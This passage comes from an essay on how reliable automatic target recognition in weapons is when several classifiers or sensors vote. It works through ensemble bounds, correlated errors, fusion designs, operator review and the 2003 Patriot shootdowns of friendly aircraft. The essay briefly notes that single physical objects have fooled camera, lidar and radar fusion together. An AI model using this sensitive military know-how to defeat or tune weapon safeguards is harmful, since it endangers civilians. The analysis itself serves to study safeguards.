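They then averaged each number over all the pictures. The upper bound is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and the lower bound is the share that all of them get right. Suppose a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. If two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, the upper bound is two thirds and the lower bound is one third.

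No vote can recover an object that every detector got wrong, and a sensible vote never discards one that every detector got right, so the reliability of a vote lies between the two bounds. Nagao and Machida define reliability as the probability that the system outputs no error, so a system can drop a doubtful detection without failing. This definition also suits a munition that can hold its fire.

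They compared three rules. The "any" rule keeps every detection, even if only one detector made it. The majority rule keeps a detection if at least half of the detectors made it, so two out of four are enough. The unanimity rule keeps only detections that all the detectors made. They scored the results with mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections.

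### Five models and five cameras

The table shows the bounds and the score under each rule. The rows with several cameras use YOLOv8n alone.

| Detectors | Upper bound | Lower bound | Score, any | Score, majority | Score, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Three models | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Four models | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
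| Five models | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| One model, three cameras | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| One model, five cameras | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

At least one of the five detectors was right on 96% of objects, compared with 81% for YOLOv8n alone. All five were right on only 63%. The gap between 63% and 96% leaves a lot of room for a good voting rule, but the three rules used little of it. RetinaNet, the best single model, scored 0.588, higher than any vote among all five. Only the majority vote among four models, at 0.609, clearly beat it.

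The five models also shared errors. On 4.4% of objects, all five were wrong. If their errors had been independent and each model had been wrong on 19% of objects, as YOLOv8n was, all five would have been wrong on only 0.03%. Part of the excess comes from a small number of objects that the detectors consistently missed.

Adding cameras helped less than adding models, and the score fell under every voting rule as the number of cameras grew. The five cameras were 30 centimetres apart. Alone, the side cameras scored much lower than the central one (0.21 to 0.39, compared with 0.52). The researchers scored all five against the objects as the central camera saw them, so a box in the right place for a side camera could count as wrong. Aligning the pictures first might have made the extra cameras more useful. But the pictures would still all have gone to the same model, which would probably mislabel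 the farm truck from every angle if it had a blind spot for pipe racks.

Combining models with similar architectures also added little. The researchers added two more YOLO models, for a total of seven detectors, and tested all 35 groups of three. The group of three YOLO models had an upper bound of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for FCOS and SSD as a pair. It also scored lower than YOLOv8n alone under every voting rule.

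But a high upper bound does not guarantee a good vote. RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD had the highest upper bound of any group of three, at 0.947, yet FCOS alone scored higher than their vote under every rule. Of the 105 results from 35 groups and three rules, only one beat RetinaNet alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in 15 language models. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. A buyer who sees only the upper bound could pay for several models and get a worse weapon than one model would provide.

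Nagao and Machida suggest the "any" or majority rule when the upper bound is high and unanimity when the lower bound is high, because these choices were associated with better scores in their tests. That advice may suit a driverless car, for which missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing, but it does not suit a weapon, for which a false detection can kill somebody. The pictures come from one simulated town, and the researchers have not yet tested their measures on real photographs.

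### Three classifiers and a civilian vehicle

The bounds count a missed object and a false detection as the same kind of error, so they cannot show how a rule would affect civilians. Suppose instead that a weapon has three classifiers. Each mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target 2% of the time, and each recognises a real target 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the weapon wrongly identifies a civilian vehicle as a target is:

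Majority: 3 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.118%

Unanimity: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008%

Now suppose that the shared fraction is 30%. Then 0.6 of the 2 percentage points come from causes that fool all three classifiers together. On the other 99.4% of civilian vehicles, each classifier errs independently with a chance q of 1.4 / 99.4, or about 1.41%:

Majority: 0.6% + 99.4% × [3 × q × q × (1 − q) + q × q × q] = 0.66%

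Unanimity: 0.6% + 99.4% × q × q × q = 0.60%

The table adds the "any" rule and the effect on real targets, with the same shared fraction for missed targets.

| Rule | Civilian vehicles misidentified, independent errors | The same, 30% shared | Real targets recognised, independent errors | The same, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 2% | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Any | 5.9% | 4.7% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
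| Majority | 0.118% | 0.66% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Unanimity | 0.0008% | 0.60% | 72.9% | 77.5% |

If errors are independent, moving from majority to unanimity makes wrongful engagements about 150 times rarer. With a shared fraction of 30%, the same change prevents only 9% of them, because unanimity can't remove errors that all three classifiers share. Unanimity still makes the weapon miss many more real targets, and adding classifiers increases the misses. Five independent classifiers that each recognise 90% of targets would all recognise only 59% of them.

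*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the same trade-off with real classifiers, which identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Accepting a label only when two classifiers agreed gave the highest precision (93.0% of the speakers labelled as public were members of the public). Accepting it when either of two classifiers assigned it gave the highest recall (the system found 85.4% of the public speakers). A majority vote among three classifiers gave the best balance and was right on 87.7% of speakers, against 84.7% to 86.7% for the individual classifiers. If the three classifiers' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All three used the same underlying model, so they are a poor example of a diverse group.

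### The Condorcet jury theorem

Confidence in voting often rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose n people, where n is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with a probability equal to the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

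Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is greater than one half, the sum rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters and 90.1% with nine. If p is less than one half, adding voters makes the majority worse. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes uses of the theorem in AI, including voting systems that detect colon cancer in tissue images, and warns that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the benefit of a majority.

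The theorem requires independent votes, which a secret ballot does not ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and surroundings, and these common causes correlate their votes. Considering only cases with the same common causes can restore independence. But in misleading cases each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which breaks the theorem's other condition.

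To avoid this problem, the entry offers a weaker theorem, which assumes that voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit below 1, equal to the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth plus half the share in which it is neutral. For example, if a rack of pipes would mislead most possible classifiers on 1% of civilian vehicles, a very large group voting by majority would misidentify at least that 1%. Eckhardt and Lee's model of software implies the same.

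Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate a similar limit for a model in which all voters are about equally good and each voter's error depends partly on a factor common to all:

error of a very large majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying scores. Language models from different families had a measured average ρ of about 0.6. If targeting classifiers had the same correlation and each misidentified 2% of civilian vehicles, even an unlimited number of them voting together would misidentify about 0.4%. Nobody has published this correlation for targeting classifiers, so the example only illustrates how little a large group might gain.

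*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) gives a rougher rule of thumb. It estimates that a large group of classifiers with a correlation of λ between each pair behaves like about 1/λ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, close to that of the three classifiers above, even a very large group would perform like about three independent ones. This estimate is too optimistic for rare errors. Three independent classifiers would misidentify 0.118% of civilian vehicles, but with a shared fraction of 30%, a majority vote would misidentify at least 0.6%, however many classifiers voted.

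Correlated errors can make a majority vote either better or worse than independent errors would. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, worked out every way in which three classifiers' errors can overlap when each is wrong on 2 of 20 objects. If all six errors fall on different objects, the vote is right every time. If they fall in pairs on three objects, the vote is wrong on those three and right only 85% of the time, which is worse than a single classifier at 90%. Independent errors would give 97.2%. With many classifiers the loss can be greater, and *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that a majority vote can make up to twice as many errors as its average member.

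Classifiers that never miss the same real target are the best arrangement for a majority vote and the worst for a unanimous one. If three classifiers each miss 2 of 20 real targets with no overlap, a majority vote recognises all 20 but a unanimous vote recognises only 14. An army therefore has to choose the models and the voting rule together.

### When a wrongful attack is worse than a missed target

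A majority vote treats the two kinds of error alike. In their model, Li and Hai instead weight each error by how often it can occur and how much harm it does. In terms of a weapon, they choose the rule with the lowest value of:

loss = chance of missing a real target + κ × chance of misidentifying a civilian vehicle

κ = (civilian vehicles / real targets) × (harm of a wrongful attack / harm of a missed target)

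They prove that the best rule never becomes more permissive as κ rises. In the example with independent errors, unanimity misses 24.3 percentage points more real targets than a majority vote and misidentifies 0.1176 points fewer civilian vehicles, so it is the better rule if κ is greater than 24.3 / 0.1176, or about 207. If the weapon meets 20 civilian vehicles for every real target, κ exceeds 207 when a wrongful attack is more than about ten times as bad as a missed target. With a shared fraction of 30%, κ must exceed about 310, which means a wrongful attack must be more than about 15 times as bad.

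Unequal harms therefore favour unanimity, but less strongly when the detectors share errors, because unanimity then prevents fewer wrongful attacks. To do the calculation, somebody must also decide how many missed targets are as bad as one dead driver. A commander may find that number hard to defend in public, but choosing a majority vote without stating a number still implies a judgement about it.

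Li and Hai tested the approach on 28 language models that judged facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. Choosing the voting rule according to the two harms reduced the loss by 13% compared with majority voting, even when they assumed independent errors. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it by about another 3% of the original loss. They tested values of κ from 0.25 to 4, far below those in the weapon example, so the relative importance of the two steps could be quite different for targeting. At the high values in the weapon example, rare shared errors account for most of the loss, and they are the hardest errors to measure.

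### Holding fire or asking a person

When the vote is split, the weapon can usually hold its fire, gather more pictures or ask an operator instead of choosing between "attack" and "ignore", unless it is defending against an incoming missile. Disagreement is a useful signal because a narrow majority is less reliable. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

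Suppose the weapons in the example meet 2,000 civilian vehicles and 100 real targets. They attack when all three classifiers report a target, ask an operator when exactly two do, and otherwise move on. If errors are independent, the weapons attack about 73 real targets and almost certainly no civilian vehicles. The operator receives about 27 queries, two or three of them about civilian vehicles. An operator who answered them all correctly would combine the 97.2% recognition rate of the majority rule with the wrongful engagement rate of unanimity. Asking an operator is therefore better than either rule alone if the operator has a working connection, enough time and a good view of the vehicle.

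An operator who approves every query turns the system back into a majority vote. This is a real risk because about nine in ten queries concern real targets, so the operator may stop looking carefully. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a paper on AI systems that settle bets on events, cites an experiment in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The paper suggests that showing people the system's confidence or the pattern of disagreement may help more. For a weapon, this could mean showing the operator that one classifier labelled the vehicle a farm truck, rather than a written argument that it is a launcher.

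### Unanimous and wrong

The main objection to relying on disagreement is that agreement may give false assurance. With a shared fraction of 30%, the same 2,000 civilian vehicles and 100 real targets produce the following results:

| Classifiers reporting a target | Real targets | Civilian vehicles | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 18.1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| All three | 77.5 | 12.0 | 13% |

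The operator checks about 19 split votes, of which one on average concerns a civilian vehicle, while the weapons attack 12 other civilian vehicles without a check. A unanimous verdict is now about twice as likely to be wrong as a split one. A commander who assumed independence would expect about one unanimous verdict in 4,600 to concern a civilian vehicle, but the true figure is about one in seven.

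The example exaggerates the reversal, because the shared fraction leaves out causes that would fool only two of the classifiers. But in Li and Hai's model too, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if the voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

Gunn et al. (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* how a rare hidden fault produces this effect in police line-ups. They assumed, from published experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. It then falls, because a longer run of identical answers is more likely to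 come from a biased line-up. Under a rule in the Talmud with a similar effect, the court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had found guilty.

Because most unanimous verdicts in the example are correct, checking some of them is better than refusing to attack whenever the classifiers agree. If an operator reviewed one in ten unanimous verdicts at random before an attack, this would add about nine checks and have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 civilian vehicles. If the operator recognised the vehicle as civilian, the commander could stop the weapons and look for the classifiers' shared blind spot.

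## Camera, radar and infrared in target recognition

Classifiers that vote on the same photograph can agree on a wrong label because the photograph is misleading. A truck's rack of irrigation pipes, for example, may resemble launch tubes from every angle. A different kind of sensor measures something else about the truck, such as its heat or how it reflects radio waves, so varying the sensors is the strongest candidate for design diversity that keeps classifiers from failing together. It could even produce the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described, in which scenes that are hard for one version are easy for another. But classifiers that use different sensors still share training scenes, labels, measurement timing, a definition of a target and usually the network that merges their signals.

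### What each sensor measures

Automatic target recognition is software that labels military objects in sensor data. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists the technology's purposes as better intelligence, less collateral damage and friendly fire, and eventually support for autonomous platforms.

An ordinary camera records reflected visible light, so it needs illumination and a clear view. Taparia, Ngu and colleagues note in *VLC Fusion* (2025) that detectors using colour images perform much worse in low light or fog. Detectors using lidar, which measures shape and distance with laser pulses, cope with darkness but can perform worse in rain.

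An infrared camera records heat radiation, so it can show a vehicle at night or through smoke. However, the radiation depends on the surface as well as its temperature. With temperatures in kelvin, the total is roughly proportional to:

ε × (temperature of the object)⁴ + (1 − ε) × (temperature of the surroundings)⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter and close to 0 for polished metal. Suppose a vehicle panel is at 57 °C and its surroundings are at 17 °C. If the panel is painted, with an emissivity of 0.9, it appears to the camera to be at about 54 °C. If it is bare metal with an emissivity of 0.1, it appears to be at about 22 °C, so the 40-degree difference from its surroundings shrinks to 5 degrees. Real cameras detect only part of the infrared band, so the exact figures would differ.

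Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, which give an object's distance and speed. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft or satellite carries the antenna along a path, and software combines the echoes from successive positions as if they came from one very long antenna. This produces a detailed image, day or night and through cloud, but the image looks very different from a photograph. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that radar and optical images also tend to be taken from different angles and at different times, which makes them hard to align.

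These differences help against some deceptions. A plywood launcher painted to look real might fool a camera, but it would have no engine heat and its radar echo would probably be weak. An enemy could add a heater and sheet metal to the decoy. The farm truck carrying steel pipes is harder to tell from a launcher, because its engine is also warm and the pipes are metal cylinders like launch tubes. A sensor that easily distinguishes metal from plywood may be no better than a camera at distinguishing a pipe from a launch tube.

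### Where the signals meet

Engineers can combine data from different sensors at different stages of processing. In early fusion, they stack the raw measurements, for example by adding an infrared picture to a colour picture as a fourth channel, and feed everything to one network. In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, which turns the measurements into features (internal numbers that describe edges, textures and shapes). Further layers then merge the features before the system chooses a label. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has a complete detector, and a rule combines their labels.

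Only decision-level fusion keeps the channels separate enough to check one against another. The other methods produce a single label, and an operator cannot tell from it whether the infrared image supported the photograph. Systems described as "late fusion", the usual name for combining signals near the end, do not always produce separate labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term both for systems that merge predictions and for those that merge high-level features. A weapons buyer would therefore have to ask whether each sensor can produce a label on its own.

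Separate detectors can miss targets that a single network might recognise by combining the sensor data. For example, a faint outline in a photograph and a faint warm patch in the same place might together be enough for one network to recognise a tank, while two separate detectors would each stay below their thresholds. Zhou and colleagues report that most recent camera-radar systems use mid-level fusion because it lets the sensors complement each other.

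### Camouflaged model tanks

*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on a task close to targeting. The researchers fitted a drone with infrared, multispectral and polarisation cameras. The multispectral camera records 25 narrow bands of light, most of them just beyond the visible range. The polarisation camera records the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on the material and roughness of the surface.

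The targets were scale models of five camouflaged vehicles: a metal and a plastic tank, a metal and a plastic missile vehicle, and a jeep. The researchers collected 3,726 sets of synchronised pictures in woodland, grassland, suburbs and towns, and trained a separate detector for each sensor on four fifths of them. They accepted a vehicle if at least two detectors identified the same class in the same place.

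| System | Mean average precision | Detections that were right | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation alone | 0.772 | 91.7% | 61.6% |
| Multispectral alone | 0.757 | 92.3% | 58.6% |
| Infrared alone | 0.731 | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| Raw images stacked in one network | 0.783 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| Merged features, three systems | 0.734 to 0.771 | 84.0% to 96.9% | 48.7% to 68.3% |
| Separate detectors and agreement rule | 0.827 | 89.9% | 70.4% |

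The sensors failed in different ways. The infrared detector missed the metal tank. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the low emissivity of metal. In complex vegetation, the multispectral detector reported plastic vehicles that were not there. Separate detectors with an agreement rule had the best overall score.

The agreement rule found more vehicles, but for a weapon that matters less than avoiding false detections. One in ten of the rule's detections was false, a larger share than for the polarisation or multispectral detector alone. The system with the lowest share of false detections, 3.1%, merged features and found less than half of the vehicles. Each percentage depends on a confidence threshold, so a stricter threshold might have reduced the agreement rule's share of false detections.

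The rule also has an exception that accepts a detection by a single sensor if the confidence score is above 0.75. This helps find vehicles that only one sensor can see, but in a weapon it would let one overconfident network bypass the check. A buyer could remove the exception, though the system would then detect fewer targets.

Wang and colleagues describe the three detectors as largely independent and unlikely to make the same false detection, but they do not report how often two detectors did so. The recall figures do not establish independence either. If the three detectors found vehicles independently at the rates in the table, at least two would find 61% of them. The reported 70% cannot be compared directly with that figure because it includes single detections that the exception let through, and the thresholds may also differ. The test set had no farm trucks or other civilian vehicles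 that resemble the targets, so the results show that the sensors complement each other in finding hidden vehicles but give little evidence of how well they would avoid mistaking civilian vehicles for targets.

### When one sensor drops out

Cloud, damage or a lost signal may force a weapon with several sensors to work without one of them, and a system that merges features can then perform very badly. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) tests CFT, a feature-merging network that Wang and colleagues also tried, on pairs of visible and infrared pictures. When one picture was missing from every pair, CFT's mean average precision fell from 0.787 to 0.350 on one dataset and from 0.975 to 0.517 on another.

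A network designed for missing sensors still scored 0.760 on the first dataset. The remaining pictures therefore contained most of the information needed to find the objects, and CFT's score fell so much because it had learned to depend on both sensors.

Zhao and colleagues found a smaller drop with photographs and synthetic aperture radar. Their larger dataset had 21,115 pairs of satellite images showing bridges, harbours, oil tanks and playgrounds. With one image missing from every pair, CFT's score fell from 0.790 to 0.526, and their own network's fell from 0.796 to 0.618. Both systems had trained with the same proportion of missing images as in the test, but a weapon's designers could not count on matching training to the conditions of use in this way.

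Some systems generate the missing image from the one that remains. This raised the score of Zhao and colleagues' network to 0.648. But a radar image generated from a photograph can't be used to check the photograph, because it contains no new evidence about the object. If the photograph makes a truck look like a launcher, the generated radar image is likely to show a launcher too.

Separate detectors make the loss easier to manage. In the earlier example of three independent classifiers, each right on 90% of real targets and wrong on 2% of civilian vehicles, a two-of-three vote recognised 97.2% of targets and misidentified 0.118% of civilian vehicles. If one sensor fails and the weapon still requires two agreeing detectors, the figures become:

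Real targets recognised: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Civilian vehicles misidentified: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

The weapon misses more targets but endangers fewer civilians. However, a commander who needs to hit the missed targets may let it attack on one sensor's label. That would misidentify 2% of civilian vehicles, 17 times as many as the original vote would.

An army could instead spread the sensors across a mixed fleet, with a camera on some munitions and an infrared sensor on others. Fog would then not disable every munition at once. But no munition would have a second sensor to check the first, so the expected number of wrongful engagements would depend only on how good each sensor is by itself.

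### Tanks at an unfamiliar distance

Models that use different sensors can still learn from the same narrow set of scenes. One widely used source is a US Army database built for automatic target recognition. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), it contains 600,000 visible and mid-wave infrared images of people, military vehicles and civilian vehicles. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes how the Army filmed the vehicles as they drove in two full circles, by day and night, at set distances of up to 5,000 metres.

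With funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, Taparia and colleagues used this database to test systems that merge visible and infrared features. They trained the systems on pictures of vehicles at 1,000-metre intervals from 1,000 to 5,000 metres. They tested them on other pictures from those distances and on pictures from 1,500, 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 metres, distances not used in training.

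| Fusion system | Familiar distances | Distances in between |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion SSD, which joins the features directly | 0.872 | 0.236 |
| Learnable Align, which matches them by location | 0.870 | 0.156 |
| VLC Fusion, the researchers' own system | 0.964 | 0.322 |

All three scores are mean average precision. The change in the scene was small. A vehicle at 1,500 metres appears two thirds as large as at 1,000 metres and a third larger than at 2,000 metres, which is within the range of sizes the systems had learned. Even so, the best system lost two thirds of its score. The two sensors offered little protection because both sets of training pictures lacked the same distances.

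This comparison covers only fused systems, so it cannot show whether a single sensor would have performed better. The scores at familiar distances may also be too high, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. A weapon developer would presumably train on more distances, but an army cannot film every combination of vehicle, load, weather and background. A farm truck missing from the visible pictures is normally missing from the infrared pictures too, because one team filmed both.

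After merging the sensors' features, VLC Fusion adjusts the result using a general vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about the scene, such as whether it is dark. This makes the system more accurate but adds another component on which both sensors depend. If the model wrongly reports darkness, the error affects how the system uses both sensors.

### Disturbing one sensor at a time

Zhou and colleagues tested whether radar makes a driving system robust to interference with the camera, and vice versa. They used nuScenes, a public collection of synchronised recordings from real roads. Two of their five fusion algorithms detect objects, and three estimate how far away each part of the scene is. The researchers simulated eight kinds of disturbance to the camera image, mostly blurring, and three kinds to the radar data: wrong distances, missing points and false points. They disturbed only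 one sensor at a time.

The table shows the effects of the strongest vertical blur and of the largest distance error. Precision is mean average precision for detection, and error is the average error in estimated depth.

| Algorithm | Task | Camera disturbed | Radar disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Object detection | precision −25% | precision −4% |
| CRN | Object detection | precision −25% | precision −8% |
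| RC-PDA | Depth estimation | error +175% | error +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth estimation | error +412% | error +13% |
| DORN | Depth estimation | error +333% | error +17% |

Image blur and distance errors can't be measured on the same scale, so the two columns do not show that cameras are more fragile than radars. But the pattern held across all the disturbances. Moderate blurring did nearly as much damage as the strongest blurring, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detection scores by less than 3%.

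The radar column is less reassuring than it looks. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detection algorithms usually find candidate objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar measurements that match them. This filter removes most false radar points, but it also removes most correct ones that contradict the camera, so radar can do little to correct the camera's errors. If a weapon used this design and its camera labeled a truck as a launcher, the system might discard the radar evidence against that label.

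The researchers recommend estimating how reliable each sensor is and giving less weight to the unreliable one. They have not tested this design, and they acknowledge that disagreement between a camera and a radar does not show which is wrong. Comparing each sensor's readings with predictions based on earlier ones might help. Even the best design for a car could be a poor one for a weapon. A car has to resolve the disagreement because it must keep driving, but a munition can usually hold its fire when its sensors disagree. Giving less weight to the sensor that disagrees would remove that protection.

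The study's findings are limited because it simulated the disturbances on recordings and tested only open-source algorithms, none of which used early fusion. It also disturbed only one sensor at a time, so the results do not cover interference that affects several sensors at once.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests of whether one object can mislead several kinds of sensor. In 2021, one team misled a camera and a lidar at once with a single physical object, which defeated every detector they tried that combined the two. In 2024, another team misled a camera, a lidar and a radar with one object. A 2022 study found that training a system to resist interference with one sensor can make it more vulnerable through another. All this work concerned driving, and the researchers designed their objects to mislead. Still, it shows that an object which misleads one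 sensor can also mislead others, since they all respond to the same physical thing. It is unknown whether an innocent load on a truck could have the same effect by chance.

The sensors must also observe the object at the same moment and in the same place. The survey describes an experiment where delaying the lidar by one frame cut a fused detector's accuracy by 88.5%. A truck at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, so the system can match a late measurement to empty road or to the vehicle behind.

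Decision-level fusion can also have this problem. In Wang and colleagues' pictures, the smallest vehicles covered about 26 by 26 pixels in an image 2,448 pixels wide, so an offset of 27 pixels, about 1.1% of the width, was enough to keep two sensors' boxes from overlapping. The researchers enlarged small boxes to allow for this. Without the enlargement, mean average precision fell from 0.827 to 0.260. On a crowded road, however, larger boxes create a risk that the infrared signal of a tank might seem to confirm the camera's label for a civilian truck next to it.

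### A pickup in any wavelength

A labelling mistake can affect the detectors for every sensor. Wang and colleagues marked each vehicle's position separately in each type of image, so a badly drawn box in one was not copied to the others, but they used the same five class names throughout. If a labeller mistakes a farm truck in a photograph for a launcher and the matching infrared and radar images get the same label, all three detectors learn the mistake. Having separate teams label each sensor's images would reduce this risk, but a person often needs the photograph to interpret a radar image.

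Even a perfect classifier can only tell which class on its list an object belongs to. *FDCT* (2025), a study of target classification with several sensors, lists the ten vehicle classes in the US Army database. Eight are military systems, such as the T72 tank and the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle, and two are "pickup" and "sport vehicle". Both farmers and fighters drive pickups. If an army put pickups on the target list because an enemy mounts machine guns on them, a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor could all identify a farmer's vehicle as a pickup, and the weapon would attack it. All three sensors would share this failure, though none had misidentified the vehicle.

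More detailed classes would help with some vehicles, because several sensors could check a visible category such as "pickup with a mounted gun". No similar visible category exists for people who may lawfully be attacked. An infrared camera can show a warm body, a radar can show that it is moving, and a camera may show clothing or a rifle. Under the law of armed conflict, however, whether somebody is a civilian depends on whether they belong to an armed force or group, and a civilian's protection from attack depends on whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his animals, and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes. Some of the relevant facts concern what a person did an hour earlier or intends to do next, which these sensors cannot detect.

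## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft that their software had classified as enemy missiles. In both cases, other checks came between the classification and the launch, so the inquiries show whether checks that look separate fail separately. Unlike a learned perception model, the software applied rules that people had written.

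A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies the objects the radar tracks and shows them to the crew as symbols. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. The batteries' main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged their missile defence a substantial success.

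Friendly aircraft also flew about 41,000 sorties. If each of 60 batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. Even with an error rate of one in a million, they would have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile two or three times. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, counts two friendly aircraft among eleven Patriot engagements, or 18%.

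### A Tornado with a silent transponder

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A board of inquiry, whose conclusions appear in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado's flight path met a Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles as it began to descend. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile available worldwide. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

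Several checks could have prevented this, including identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal queries an aircraft and its transponder replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification.

The software's criteria already counted a missing reply as a characteristic of a missile, so when the Patriot crew saw that the aircraft had not answered, they were looking at evidence the computer had already used. The same fault undermined the safeguard on the aircraft's side, because the procedures for flying with a broken transponder could not help the Tornado's crew, who did not know theirs was broken.

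The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. A second mode protects against wrong codes in the first, but it may depend on the same power supply.

Information from outside the battery would have been more independent. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. It thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The missing equipment may also have made it harder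 to obtain the Mode 1 codes, in which case the delay weakened both the Mode 1 check and the crew's access to outside information.

The crew were the last check, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi weapons or false alarms, so the crew and the software started from the same assumption about what a dangerous object looked like.

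### A missile that was not there

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. Hawley explains that the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary. One battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

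The command centre then ordered the launchers to ready status. According to Hawley, the officer in charge wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The second look failed because the order to prepare the weapon also, in effect, authorised the attack.

Hawley attributes the missile track to radar interference and says there was no missile. When the interceptor neared the missile's predicted position, its seeker began to search for a target. It found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed.

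The seeker was a second sensor with its own measurements, but in this case it led a missile launched at a false track to a real aircraft, and someone died. Its task was to find something to hit, and Hawley describes no stage at which it could reject an aircraft as the wrong kind of object. Similarly, a munition's infrared camera does not protect the truck driver if it only guides the munition towards whatever the first camera has labelled a launcher.

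### Why a second battery agreed

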